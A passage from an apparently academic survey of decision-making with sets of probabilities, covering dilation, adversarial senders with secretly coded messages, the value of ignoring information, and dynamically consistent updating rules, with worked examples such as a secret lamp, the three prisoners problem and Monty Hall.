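| H matches E, when E and its link to H are unknown | Stops | Stops | Acts | No answer |
| Guard's answer, bet on A's pardon | Stops | Acts | Acts | Stops |
| Guard's answer, bet against A's pardon | Stops | Stops | Stops | Acts |
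| A remark the sender could have kept to itself | Stops | Stops | Acts | No answer |

Maximum likelihood and Dempster's rule withstand the last message because they keep only measures on which the sender was certain to make the remark, so the remark gives no evidence about H. They treat a missing medical result the same way, so a patient with a 99% chance of being healthy keeps that chance. But this lets the sender hide bad news. If it suppresses every result that shows the disease, the agent will still think each of those patients is 99% likely to be healthy.

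The sender can also discredit an honest warning. Suppose the sender reports a negative result from a test of H that is right 70% of the time, and the agent thinks the sender may have run the test up to twenty times to get that result. An agent who updates by maximum likelihood assumes the sender ran all twenty tests, since that makes a negative result most probable, and the probability of H stays at almost exactly 1/2. If the sender ran a single test and reported it honestly, the probability should have fallen to 0.3.

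Dempster's rule and the geometric rule each protect the agent on only one side of the bet on the pardon. An agent could choose whichever rule protects it on the side it expects to face, but it would then be choosing its beliefs to suit its plans, and would still be open to a sure loss. The geometric rule also gives no result when any measure assigns the message probability zero. This happens in the second and last rows because the agent can't rule out that the message was impossible.

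Under generalized Bayes' rule, every message in the table stops the agent from acting, though nobody can use the rule to inflict a sure loss. With α at 0.4, relative maximum likelihood avoids sure loss in both the prisoners' problem and the lamp example, but four of the five messages still stop the agent. At a prior of 1/2, the lamp stops the agent under all of the rules because its colours are equally probable under every coding, so comparing how well the measures predicted the message doesn't distinguish the codings.

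## Ignoring or refusing the message

No updating rule in the last section protects the agent from the secret lamp when the probability of H starts at 1/2. The agent could instead refuse to look at the lamp, or look and then decide as if it hadn't. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent with a single prior can't do better with either policy than by using the message. An agent with a credal set can.

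### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent with one measure p can choose an option now, or first observe the result B of a free experiment. By the law of total probability, the expected utility of any option f is an average of its later values:

Eₚ(f) = sum over B of p(B) · Eₚ(f | B)

After seeing B, the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility given B, which is at least as good as f. Waiting is therefore worth

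sum over B of p(B) · (max over g of Eₚ(g | B)) ≥ Eₚ(f)

This holds for every f, including the option that looks best now. Waiting is strictly better unless that option would still be a best choice after every possible result.

If the agent in the running example knows that red means H is true, seeing the lamp raises its expected utility from 0.5 to 1, because it then acts only when acting has the higher utility. If it instead assigns each coding a probability of exactly 1/2, the colour gives it no information about H and its expected utility stays at 0.5. Ordinary persuasion at the sender's limit also leaves the agent's expected utility unchanged.

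The proof assumes that the agent's later choice is the best one according to p, the same measure used to value the experiment now. With a credal set, the agent has to make one choice for all the measures. An agent that uses maximin does nothing after either colour. Under the measure on which red means H is true, acting after red would have been worth 2, and under the reverse coding, so would acting after blue. Under every measure in the set, the agent gets 0 because it never acts, when it could have had 0.5 by acting without looking.

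Good's argument can fail for an agent with a single prior too. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, points out that it assumes the agent is certain it will update by conditioning. Suppose an agent knows that red means H is true, but fears that it will later confuse the colours and trust its mistake. If the chance of this is m, looking is worth

(1 − m) · 1 + m · (−0.5) = 1 − 1.5m

which is less than 0.5 when m is above 1/3. An agent with a credal set has a similar reason to refuse the message, though it knows exactly how it will update. It expects to make a choice later that it considers bad now.

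### Paying not to know

The agent in the running example would pay almost 0.5 to keep the lamp switched off. If it pays a fee k, it expects 0.5 − k under every measure, whereas if it sees the lamp, it will do nothing and get 0. Maximin and the unanimity rule give the same result. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, 2008) examines whether a rational agent would ever pay to avoid free information.

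Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, describe a conflict between the attractive positions that it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence before a decision and that a rational agent may have imprecise beliefs.

The strength of the conflict depends on the decision rule. An agent that uses minimax regret without randomizing acts after either colour, so it has no reason to pay. Maximality and E-admissibility permit an agent to act after either colour, and if it breaks ties by doing what it would have done without the message, it has no reason to pay either. An agent is willing to pay because it expects to stop, not because the range is wide. If it could look at the lamp and then act anyway, it would get the same 0.5 without paying.

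This willingness gives an adversary another way to exploit the agent. The sender can threaten to switch on the lamp unless the agent pays 0.4. The agent pays, acts, and expects 0.1. The sender can repeat the threat before every bet.

The agent also has to refuse early enough. If it decides in advance to accept nothing from a source, it learns nothing from that source. But if it notices that a message has arrived and then declines to read it, it may already have learned something, since the sender might send messages more often when H is false. De Cooman and Zaffalon's example of a missing medical result showed how much missing information can dilate an agent's probabilities when the agent doesn't know why it is missing.

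### A doctor who ignores an address

In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) defend ignoring a message after receiving it. In their example, a doctor trying to decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but the doctor has no idea which ones. Many doctors would ignore the address, and Grünwald and Halpern argue that this is often sensible.

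Their simplest case has an unknown Y, which is either 0 or 1, and an observation X. The agent must predict Y and loses 1 if it is wrong. It knows that P(Y = 1) = 2/3 but nothing about how X relates to Y, so its credal set contains every joint measure that assigns Y = 1 that probability.

Before seeing X, the best plan is to predict 1 whatever the value of X. This has an expected loss of 1/3 under every measure in the set. After the agent sees X and conditions on it, the probability that Y = 1 ranges from 0 to 1, whichever value X took. Each prediction is now certain to be wrong under some measure in the set, so the minimax choice, which has the smallest worst-case expected loss, is to choose between them by tossing a fair coin. This has an expected loss of 1/2.

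The agent that conditions doesn't make up for this under favourable measures, because its expected loss is 1/2 under all of them. If P(Y = 1) were 0.99, ignoring X would give an expected loss of 0.01, while conditioning would still give 1/2.

An agent could also avoid the problem by putting a probability distribution on the possible links between X and Y. Grünwald and Halpern show that with a uniform distribution and no past cases, seeing X doesn't change the agent's probability for Y, so the agent ignores X. With a small sample, though, the agent can do worse than if it ignored X. Suppose P(Y = 1) is p and the agent has seen one past case, in which X and Y were both 1. If X is 1 again, the agent's probability that Y is 1 becomes 4p / (p + 3). For p = 0.45 this is 0.52, so a single case reverses its prediction. If X and Y are in fact unrelated, the new prediction is wrong 55% of the time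 instead of 45%. With more data, the agent does almost as well in the worst case as one that ignores X, and much better in most other cases.

### Two games against a bookie

The agent recommends one prediction before the observation and another after it, even though it uses the same set and the same worst-case rule both times. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, explain this by imagining a bookie who picks a measure from the agent's set and wins whatever the agent loses. The recommended prediction depends on whether the bookie picks the measure before or after the observation.

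In one game, the bookie picks a measure first. Chance then draws an observation from it, both players see the observation, and the agent acts without knowing which measure the bookie picked. In the example with P(Y = 1) = 2/3, the bookie can do no better than pick a measure under which X and Y are independent. The agent's lowest achievable expected loss is then 1/3, which it can guarantee by always predicting 1. Conditioning the whole set of measures on the observation and then choosing by the worst case is the wrong response in this game.

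In the other game, both players see the observation before the bookie picks a measure. The bookie may pick any measure in the set that gave the observation a positive probability, and Y is then drawn from that measure conditioned on the observation. The agent has to guard against every probability from 0 to 1, so conditioning is right here, and the agent should choose each action with equal probability.

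Grünwald and Halpern conclude that the agent isn't really inconsistent, as long as it keeps track of which game it is playing. In the second game, the bookie also learns from the observation and may gain more from it than the agent. They add that most agents don't face an actual bookie, and use the worst case only because they don't know which measure is right.

The second game weakens what the agent knew at the start. If the bookie chooses a new measure after each observation, it can always choose one on which Y is 0, so over many rounds Y need not equal 1 in two thirds of cases. The first game is the better model for a lamp whose coding is fixed before it lights up. The agent knows that H is true half the time, and nobody can change that after the colour appears, so always acting is worth 0.5 on average under either coding.

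The two games lead to the same advice if the credal set is rectangular. A set is rectangular if combining the message probabilities from one measure in the set with conditional probabilities from others, chosen separately for each message, always gives a measure in the set. Grünwald and Halpern prove that conditioning on the message and then minimizing the worst-case loss is, in this case, also an optimal plan when made before the message arrives.

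For example, suppose red and blue are equally likely, and the probability of H lies between 0.2 and 0.4 after red and between 0.6 and 0.9 after blue, in any combination. Conditioning leads the agent to act only after blue, which guarantees it 0.4. Always acting would guarantee only 0.2. The lamp's set is not rectangular because it lacks a measure on which H is certainly false, which a rectangular set would have to include. Lim showed that the agent behaves as if it had added a measure of this kind.

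### When ignoring is the best plan

Grünwald and Halpern give a sufficient condition for the first game. Some plan that ignores X is minimax optimal if, for every probability distribution of Y that the set allows, the set contains a measure that gives Y that distribution and makes X and Y independent.

The lamp satisfies this condition if the set includes the measure that gives each coding a probability of 1/2. Under that measure the colour is useless, so no plan is worth more than 0.5, and always acting is worth 0.5 under every measure. The agent can therefore ignore the lamp without believing that the colour is unrelated to H. Ignoring it is the best response to one measure under which the two are unrelated, and the code c* plays the same role as that measure in Cheng's proof. Grünwald and Halpern note that this measure depends on the losses the agent faces, so another decision might call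 for a different one.

In the three prisoners problem, whether an agent can ignore the guard's answer depends on the bet. If prisoner A doesn't know how the guard chooses between true answers, an agent betting on A's pardon can ignore the answer, since the guard might choose at random, which would leave A's chance at 1/3. But a bet on C's pardon that gains 3 or loses 2 is favourable only if C's chance is above 0.4. Before the guard answers, C's chance is 1/3, so the bet is unfavourable. Once he names B, C's chance is between 1/2 and 1, so the bet's expected value is at least 0.5 under every measure, and an agent that ignored the answer would miss a favourable bet.

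Ignoring the colour can also be wrong when the agent knows something about the coding. Let c be the probability that red means H is true. Acting only after red has an expected utility of 1.5c − 0.5, which exceeds the 0.5 from ignoring the colour when c is above 2/3. If every measure puts c between 0.7 and 0.9, acting only after red has an expected utility between 0.55 and 0.85, so it is better under every measure. If c might be as low as 0.6, it guarantees only 0.4, and ignoring the colour is safer even though red is evidence for H under every measure.

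### Conditioning on part of what was observed

The agent can also use only part of the information in a message, by grouping the possible messages and conditioning on which group the message belongs to. Grünwald and Halpern call this C-conditioning, where C is the chosen grouping. It is the same as ordinary conditioning if each message has its own group, and the same as ignoring the message if all messages share one group.

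Suppose the lamp comes with a siren that the agent understands. The siren sounds in 80% of cases where H is false and 20% of cases where H is true, however the lamp is coded. Each message consists of the state of the lamp and the state of the siren, and the agent can group the messages by whether the siren sounds, ignoring the lamp.

| What the agent conditions on | What it does | Guaranteed expected utility |
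|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always acts | 0.5 |
| The siren | Acts if the siren is silent | 0.7 |
| The siren and the colour | Never acts | 0 |

The middle policy is the best plan here. If the two codings were equally likely, the colour would give no information beyond what the siren gives, so no plan could guarantee more than 0.7.

### Calibration

Grouping messages also connects updating with calibration, a standard that statisticians use for forecasters. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance, and likewise for her other forecasts. Grünwald and Halpern extend the idea to sets of probabilities. Two messages belong to the same group if the updating rule gives the agent the same set of probabilities for Y after either one. The rule is calibrated if, for each group, conditioning the original set on "one of these messages arrived"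 gives exactly the set that the rule gives.

Generalized Bayes' rule fails this test for the lamp. It gives H the range 0 to 1 after both red and blue, so the two colours belong to the same group. One of them always appears, so conditioning on the group leaves H at exactly 1/2. An agent that always reports the range 0 to 1 is like a forecaster who knows that it rains on half of all days but has no idea whether it will rain on any particular day.

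This only partly supports White's complaint about dilation. The test uses only the agent's probabilities for H and omits their connection to the coding, and Joyce relied on that connection in his reply to White.

Calibration alone is a weak requirement. If X always equals Y, but the agent has no idea how likely Y is, a rule that ignores X is calibrated even though conditioning on X would reveal Y exactly. Grünwald and Halpern therefore require sharp calibration, meaning that no other calibrated rule gives sets that are at least as narrow after every message and narrower after some. For any convex credal set, they prove that conditioning on some grouping is sharply calibrated, and that every sharply calibrated rule amounts to conditioning on some grouping. If the set is also rectangular, ordinary conditioning is sharply calibrated. An earlier conference version stated the result about groupings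 without requiring convexity, but the journal version corrected a significant error in that part.

A calibrated rule need not lead to the best decisions. The two goals do not conflict in the ordinary Monty Hall puzzle, because always switching is minimax optimal both before the host opens a door and after the contestant has conditioned on it. Grünwald and Halpern add a small penalty for switching. Suppose this penalty is 0.05 and the penalty for ending up with a goat is 1. The contestant has picked door 1, and the host can open door 2 or door 3, so there are two ways to group his messages.

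| Contestant's policy | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Ignore which door the host opened, and keep door 1 | 0.67 |
| Condition on the opened door, then use minimax | 0.53 |
| Always switch | 0.38 |

After conditioning, the original door's probability may be as high as 1/2. At that probability, the cost of switching makes it slightly worse than staying, so the contestant hedges by switching only about half the time. But no host can make the probability 1/2 for both of the doors he might open, and a contestant who plans ahead can take advantage of that. Conditioning does even worse under the unanimity rule, which keeps the contestant at the original door, for an average loss of 0.67.

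Both groupings are calibrated here, and neither leads to the plan of always switching. An agent that chooses an updating rule because it is calibrated may therefore make worse decisions by the minimax standard.

### How well ignoring works as a defence

Ignoring the message is a complete defense against hidden coding. An agent that decides as if it hadn't seen the lamp can't be stopped by it, and keeps the 0.5 it expected at the start without paying the sender to stay silent. Ignoring the message also blocks ordinary persuasion.

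An agent that ignores or refuses messages can miss helpful ones. Suppose an accurate alarm shows red when H is false and blue when H is true. An agent that uses it can expect a value of 1 instead of 0.5. A sender that wants the agent to act when it shouldn't can defeat the alarm by mixing in identical-looking flashes from the secret lamp.

Say 60% of the flashes come from the alarm and the rest from the lamp. If the agent could tell them apart, it would follow the alarm and ignore the lamp, and expect

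0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

When it can't, red means that H is false with a probability of anywhere from 0.6 to 1. Acting only after blue guarantees 0.4 and ignoring every flash guarantees an expected 0.5, so an agent that wants the highest guarantee ignores the flashes. It then acts despite a true warning in 30% of all cases. To cause this, the sender only has to add enough flashes to bring the alarm's share of them below two thirds, and can leave the alarm unchanged.

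A policy of ignoring all unclear messages is even easier to exploit. A seller who must disclose a defect can do so in a form the agent has decided never to read. The agent should therefore check whether it can separate the part of a message it understands from the part it doesn't, as it could with the siren and the lamp. If the source controls the format, the agent may do better to insist on one it can read before agreeing to listen.

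Ignoring the message is also dangerous if it affects which bets the agent is offered. Grünwald and Halpern's defence of ignoring assumes that the agent's losses don't depend on the observation. Suppose someone who knows the lamp's coding waits to see the colour and offers the running example's bet only when H is false. An agent that still treats H as 50% likely accepts, and loses 1 each time. The offer is now evidence about H, so an agent that is unsure what it means is right to decline, and the wide range protects the agent by leading it to do so.

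The agent can choose well without knowing the coding, but it needs to know whether someone fixed the coding and the bet before the message appeared. It also needs some limit on how the message might depend on H. In the running example, an honest warning with an accuracy above two thirds is worth following, but a warning that might be evidence either for or against H is not. Finally, the agent needs a sound prior, because ignoring the message guarantees 0.5 only if H is really true half the time. An agent whose prior is badly wrong will keep acting on it while ignoring messages that could have corrected it.

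## Acting on a plan made before the message

The secret lamp's colour reveals whether H is true, but in a code the agent doesn't know. An agent can resist the lamp without ignoring messages in general, but it has to decide beforehand what it will do after each possible message and then keep to that plan.

### Four plans for the lamp

Of the agent's four simple plans for the lamp, always acting has the best worst case, so maximin favours it. The unanimity rule favours it too. Let c be the probability that red means H is true. The plans then have these expected utilities (an original calculation, like the others below that use the lamp):

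| Plan | Expected utility | Lowest and highest values | Better than never acting when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 0 | |
| Always act | 0.5 | 0.5 | c has any value |
| Act only after red | 1.5c − 0.5 | −0.5 and 1 | c is above 1/3 |
| Act only after blue | 1 − 1.5c | −0.5 and 1 | c is below 2/3 |

Always acting is the only plan that beats the status quo of never acting under every measure.

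Once red appears, acting is worth 3c − 1, which could be anything from −1 to 2. The agent has learned nothing about the coding, but it no longer counts what would have happened after blue. If red means that H is false, acting after red loses 1 and acting after blue gains 2. The colours are equally likely, so an agent that considers both still expects to gain 0.5 on average from always acting.

Under the unanimity rule, Bewley's inertia assumption allows a plan to serve as the status quo, so an agent that has planned to act will stop after red only if stopping is better under every measure. That condition fails when c is above 1/3, so the agent can update by generalized Bayes' rule, accept the full range from 0 to 1 for the probability of H, and still act.

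The same reasoning applies to any plan that no other plan beats under every measure. Suppose that after red some other choice were better than the planned one under every measure. If every measure gives red a positive probability, changing only the plan's choice after red would have produced a better plan under every measure from the start, which contradicts the assumption that no other plan beats the original.

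### Updating to fit the plan

Maximin has no status quo, so having made a plan gives a maximin agent no reason to keep to it. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, solve this by changing how the agent updates. One version of their method has five steps:

1. Before the message, choose the plan with the highest worst case over the credal set.
2. When the message arrives, find the measures that support the plan. These are the measures under which the choice it now prescribes is at least as good as any other available choice.
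3. Find the lowest expected utility that any of these supporting measures gives the prescribed choice.
4. Keep every measure in the original set that gives the prescribed choice at least this expected utility, and condition it on the message. Drop the rest.
5. Choose by maximin over the measures that remain.

The method works because the remaining measure that is worst for the prescribed choice also supports it. No other choice does better under that measure, so none can have a better worst case. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that a supporting measure always exists if every measure gives the message a positive probability and the agent may randomize. They also prove that the method keeps as many measures as possible while leaving the prescribed choice optimal.

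For the lamp, the best plan is to always act. After red, the agent drops every measure with c below 1/3, which leaves the probability of H between 1/3 and 1. Under the remaining measures, acting is at least as good as stopping, and its lowest expected utility is 0. After blue, the agent drops every measure with c above 2/3, which leaves the same range for H.

At a probability of 1/3, acting and stopping are equally good, so the agent acts only if it breaks the tie in favour of its plan. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no rule of this kind can guarantee that an agent that strictly prefers a plan will also strictly prefer carrying it out. In this case, though, the agent can avoid the tie by dropping every measure with c below 0.4 after red and every measure with c above 0.6 after blue. The range for H is then 0.4 to 1, and acting is worth at least 0.2. The agent shouldn't drop many more measures,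 because a range of 0.6 to 1 after either colour would lie entirely above the original 1/2 and expose it to a sure loss.

An agent that updates this way can still heed warnings. Suppose the lamp comes with the siren from the previous section, which is right 80% of the time, so that the best plan is to act only if the siren is silent. After silence and a red light, the agent drops the measures with c below 1/9 and acts. If the siren sounds, the plan is to do nothing, which is worth 0 under every measure, so the agent drops no measures, keeps the full range for H, and stops.

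Cheng and colleagues note that a receiver who updates in this way behaves as if it had chosen its whole plan in advance. They also prove that a sender gains nothing by sending ambiguous messages to a consistent receiver with two actions, so that result applies to this receiver.

### Beliefs that depend on the bet

The drawback of this method is that an agent's beliefs after a message depend on what it was planning to do. Suppose three agents have the same credal set. The first is considering the running example's bet. The second is considering the reverse bet, which gains 2 if H is false and loses 1 if H is true. The third is considering both bets together, which gain 1 for certain. Each plans to accept whatever the colour, and each then sees a red light. The first agent's range for H becomes 1/3 to 1, and the second's becomes 0 to 2/3. Every measure gives the third agent's plan the same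 value, so that agent drops no measures and its range is 0 to 1.

Hanany and Klibanoff show the same effect with an urn of 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow. Under the agent's measures, between 30 and 50 are red. Someone draws a ball and will tell the agent whether it is yellow. The agent must choose between a bet on black and a bet on red, each of which pays 1 if the ball is that color. If the ball is yellow, both bets pay nothing in one version of the problem and 1 in the other.

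If yellow pays nothing, a maximin agent plans to bet on black, because there might be only 30 red balls. If yellow pays 1, it plans to bet on red, which wins on exactly 80 balls, whereas black might win on only 70. Once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, it faces the same choice between black and red in both versions. Under generalized Bayes' rule, the probability of black is between 4/9 and 4/7, so the agent chooses black both times and abandons its plan in the second version. Hanany and Klibanoff's method keeps only the range from 1/2 to 4/7 in the first version and from 4/9 to 1/2 in the second, so the agent follows its plan in both.

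These ranges share the value 1/2, but the agent can't always use it in both versions. Hanany and Klibanoff show this by adding a safe option that pays 19/36 if the ball is black or red. To keep the original plans, the agent now needs a probability for black of at least 19/36 in the first version and at most 17/36 in the second. They prove more generally that the updated beliefs must depend on the options the agent turned down as well as on the plan it chose. The agent can leave out options that another option clearly beats. In *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011) give algorithms for the calculations, which they describe as easy to implement.

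Hanany and Klibanoff (2008), in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, extend the approach to minimax regret and to milder forms of ambiguity aversion. For the milder forms, one of their rules changes the weights on the measures instead of dropping any. The agent from the section on strategic senders gave the two codings equal weight and judged plans by φ(x) = −e^(−ax), with a = 1. When it updated each coding separately, the lamp stopped it 77% of the time. Under the new rule it always acts, but it gives a weight of 95% to whichever coding makes the colour it has just seen good news. That weight is chosen to offset the agent's aversion to ambiguity. The evidence doesn't support it, and using it for a different bet would be a serious mistake.

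These methods give up consequentialism, the principle that after a message only what can still happen should matter. An agent that has seen red can no longer collect the gain it would have made after blue, so counting that gain may look irrational. Hanany and Klibanoff reply that an agent choosing a rule in advance would want a consistent one, because it gives the best results as judged beforehand. This reply is strongest when the agent faces many lamps with the same coding, because it then collects the gains after one colour that make up for its losses after the other. If there is only one lamp, the agent has to care about a gain it can no longer receive. Hill (2020) argues that theorists have formalized dynamic consistency wrongly, and that a better formalization removes the tension with theories that depart from expected utility.

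### Making the set rectangular

An agent could change the credal set it starts with instead of changing how it updates. Epstein and Schneider (2003) prove that an agent using maximin at every stage is dynamically consistent if and only if it conditions every measure on the evidence and its credal set is rectangular. A set is rectangular if combining message probabilities and later beliefs from different measures in the set always gives another measure in the set. On rectangular sets, Hanany and Klibanoff's method of keeping as many measures as possible gives the same result as generalized Bayes' rule.

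The lamp's set is not rectangular, but the agent can make it so by adding the missing combinations. These are the extreme cases:

| H after red | H after blue | H before the lamp | In the original set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

The probability of H now ranges from 0 to 1 before the lamp shows anything. Always acting has a worst case of −1, acting after only one colour has a worst case of −0.5, and never acting is still worth 0. The agent's best plan is never to act, and it will keep to that plan. It has become consistent by valuing acting less before it sees the lamp. The sender therefore doesn't need a working lamp, because an agent that expects one will already decline the bet.

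In *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021) defend this kind of enlargement. They picture the credal set as a group of experts who should take into account today what they may learn tomorrow, and they add experts to form the smallest rectangular set that contains the original. In the lamp example, this means adding an expert who is certain that H is false, although every original expert gave H an even chance.

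The enlarged set also misdescribes how the lamp works. Yan (2026) points out in *The Price of Relearning* that a fixed but unknown parameter links the outcomes on different branches of a decision. If the agent chooses the worst value separately on each branch, it is no longer using the same model. The lamp's coding is a parameter of this kind, since a colour that is bad news under one coding is good news under the other. Lim has a similar reason for using planning with the original set as the benchmark, since it preserves both the agent's beliefs and its account of how the data arise.

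*A Note on Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Persuasion*, by Pahlke (2019), shows how much this choice matters for a sender. Her example is Beauchêne and colleagues' drug company, which uses a secret code to make a physician prescribe its brand-name drug instead of a generic. The brand-name drug is worth 2, and the generic is worth 3 if it works and −1 if it doesn't. If the generic has a 10% chance of failing, always prescribing the generic is worth 2.6, so the physician goes against the best plan by prescribing the brand-name drug.

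Beauchêne and colleagues concluded that the company's advantage disappears if the physician must be consistent. Pahlke disagrees. She defines rectangular beliefs jointly over messages and states of the world, and shows that the physician's choices after each message then also form the best plan made in advance. On this account, the company can still exploit a consistent physician.

However, enlarging the set changes the physician's beliefs. The enlarged set contains a measure on which the generic always fails, although the physician knew that the chance of this was 10%. Cheng objects that Pahlke achieves consistency by changing the receiver's original preference. In Cheng's example of a voter and a politician, the voter initially prefers the new policy, but the enlargement makes the voter prefer the status quo before receiving any message.

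According to Cheng, a later version of Pahlke's paper allows a correlation between the code and the truth. Such a correlation could explain many unusual beliefs about a message, but it can't justify the enlarged set for the lamp. As long as H has an overall probability of 1/2, no correlation can make H certainly false after both colours, and always acting is still worth 0.5.

### Commitment and foresight

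An agent can also bind itself to its plan without interfering with its beliefs. If, before the lamp lights up, it signs an irrevocable contract to act, its range for H can widen to 0–1 without affecting what it does. Cheng notes that his results also cover this case. Theories of persuasion usually assume that the sender can commit to a code, and he thinks it may be just as reasonable to assume that the receiver can commit to a plan.

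Foresight alone does not help an agent. Hanany and Klibanoff describe an approach, going back to the economist Robert Strotz, in which an agent correctly predicts its later choices and treats them as constraints on its plans. In the lamp example, a maximin agent that updates by generalized Bayes' rule knows it will stop after either colour. Of its four plans, it would carry out only the one in which it never acts, so it expects 0, the same as it would receive without foresight.

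But an agent that foresees the dilation has a reason to change its later incentives. Suppose it gives someone a deposit of 1.1 before the lamp lights up and gets it back only if it acts. After full dilation, acting could lose 1, but doing nothing would certainly lose 1.1, so the agent acts under both maximin and the unanimity rule. It therefore always recovers the deposit, and its expected utility is 0.5.

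The deposit becomes harmful if a sound warning arrives. If the agent learns that H has a probability of only 5%, acting is worth −0.85, which is still better than losing 1.1 by stopping. So it acts, although without the deposit it would have stopped and lost nothing. A safer contract would return the deposit after any warning the agent had listed in advance as one it understands. An agent that uses Hanany and Klibanoff's method doesn't need such a contract, because it still wants to carry out its plan after the message arrives.

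### Messages the plan did not foresee

No plan can list every possible message. Hanany and Klibanoff require consistency only for events the agent planned for, and their method requires every measure to assign the message positive probability. An agent that receives a surprising message can still ask which plan it would have made if it had thought of the message beforehand. The answer may depend on what its original probability was meant to cover.

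Suppose the agent decides that a message like this one arrives 1% of the time, and has no idea what it implies about H. If H is true half the time in all cases taken together, a low probability after this message must come with a slightly higher probability in the remaining cases. But the agent may have based its figure of 1/2 only on ordinary cases in which no such message arrived. The probability after the message can then be low without raising it anywhere else. The worst-case values of the two plans are:

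| What the agent knows | Act regardless | Act unless this message arrives |
|---|---|---|
| H is true in half of all cases | 0.500 | 0.480 |
| H is true in half of the cases without such a message | 0.485 | 0.495 |

In the first case the agent should act, as it does with the lamp. In the second, even an agent that plans ahead with maximin should stop when the message arrives. So a sender can still stop the agent by finding a kind of message outside its experience. To resist this, the agent needs evidence about how often H is true when people send it strange messages, and a good record from ordinary cases is not enough.

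### Rebuilding the set after each message

A good plan can fail if the agent replaces its credal set instead of updating it. Yan studies organizations that build a new set around their latest best estimate each time data arrive, rather than conditioning every measure in the old one. Their decisions can then depend on when they built the set, which Yan calls "ambiguity provenance".

In his example, an agent has a best estimate of 0.5 for a hypothesis and a range of 0.3 to 0.7. It receives a favourable signal that is right 80% of the time, which raises the best estimate to 0.8. Conditioning the old range gives 0.63 to 0.90, but the agent might instead build a new range of 0.7 to 0.9. It can choose a safe payoff of 0.3 or a risky bet that gains or loses 1. The bet's worst-case expected payoff is 0.26 with the conditioned range and 0.4 with the new one. An agent that planned to take the safe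 payoff after this signal therefore takes the bet if it builds the new range, although it calculated every probability correctly.

Rebuilding can also cause inaction. Suppose the agent always uses a margin of 0.2 on either side of its best estimate, so that its new range is 0.6 to 1. Someone offers it a bet that gains 5 if the hypothesis is true and loses 8 if it is false. The best plan by maximin, judged before the signal arrives, is to accept the bet only if the signal is favourable. After a favourable signal, the bet's worst-case expected gain is 0.21 under the conditioned set but −0.2 under the rebuilt one, so an agent that rebuilds its set rejects the bet it had planned to accept.

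Yan calls the loss from such changes, as judged by the earlier set, the "price of relearning". An agent can avoid this loss by rebuilding its set in a way that always agrees with conditioning. With two hypotheses, one such method is to keep every probability whose log-odds (the logarithm of p / (1 − p)) lie within a fixed distance of the best estimate's. That distance can never shrink, however much data the agent collects. Yan proves that no method can combine real ambiguity, perfect agreement with conditioning and a set that narrows to the truth, provided that some continuity conditions hold and that evidence can be arbitrarily weak and can bear on every hypothesis.

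Agents usually have good reason to narrow their set of probabilities as their data improve, so they may have to depart from some earlier plans. They can at least keep a record of the old set and the plan based on it. If an agent later finds that it should stop according to a rebuilt set, it can then check whether this is due to the message or only to how it rebuilt the set.

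## How further evidence ends the paralysis

An agent that made no plan before the message can still recover, because dilation destroys no information. If it learns the coding after seeing the secret lamp's colour, H goes to 1 under every remaining measure, or to 0 under every one, and the agent accepts the running example's bet exactly when H is true. (The calculations below that use the lamp or the running example are original.)

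Further evidence can also undo the dilation caused by other messages, though it sometimes reveals less. In the three prisoners problem, learning that the guard tosses a fair coin when he could name either of the other prisoners only returns A's chance of a pardon to 1/3, but that is enough for A to bet on it again.

### Deciding now or later

In *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, Pedersen and Wheeler describe a case in which waiting leaves an agent worse off. The agent can take a bet that gains 1 if a fair coin matches an uncertain event G and loses 1 if it doesn't, or it can pay 0.50 to avoid the bet. The probability of G lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and the coin is independent of G. Before the toss, the probability of a match is exactly 1/2, so the bet has an expected value of 0 and the agent takes it. After the toss, the probability of a match ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 whichever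 way the coin landed. The bet's lowest expected value is now −0.80, so a maximin agent pays the 0.50 and would rather have decided before the toss.

The agent does badly here because it must choose between learning the result of the toss and learning whether G is true. If it can wait to learn both, it will know whether there is a match, and can take the bet if there is and pay 0.50 if there isn't. Before the toss, this plan has an expected value of 0.25 under every measure. Even after the toss has dilated the agent's beliefs, the worst-case expected value of waiting is −0.35, which is better than paying 0.50 at once. Dilation therefore does the most harm when the agent has to act before it can learn both.

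The harm also depends on the agent's decision rule. Pedersen and Wheeler note that an agent using E-admissibility always accepts free information if it breaks ties with the least informative of the measures under which some permitted option is best. But they doubt that rationality generally requires accepting free information.

Paralysis can also stop the agent from making the inquiry that would end it. Once the lamp has shown red, let c be the probability that red means H is true. Buying the key for a fee k is worth 2c − k, because the agent will act only if H turns out to be true. If c could be 0, the worst case is −k, so an agent that uses maximin or the unanimity rule will pay nothing. If c is at least 0.01, it will pay up to 0.02. Before the lamp lit up, acting at once was worth 0.5 and waiting for both the colour and the key was worth 1. The same agent would then have paid almost 0.50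 for a guarantee of seeing the key, so it should arrange its inquiries early.

### Learning from checked messages

Often nobody will hand over the key, but the agent can work it out from messages about things it can check. Suppose a source is right 90% of the time under one coding and 10% of the time under the other. The agent's prior for the first coding ranges from 0.01 to 0.99. Each checked message that fits the first coding multiplies the odds on that coding by 0.9/0.1 = 9, whatever the measure. After three, the lowest measure's odds are

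(0.01 / 0.99) × 9³ = 7.36

which is a probability of 0.88. The table shows what the source's next message, this time about H, would then do to an agent that starts with H at 1/2. "For" and "against" describe what the message means under the first coding.

| Checked messages that fit | Lowest probability of the first coding | H after a message for it | H after a message against it |
|---|---|---|---|
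| 0 | 0.01 | 0.11 to 0.89 | 0.11 to 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.17 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.46 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.54 |
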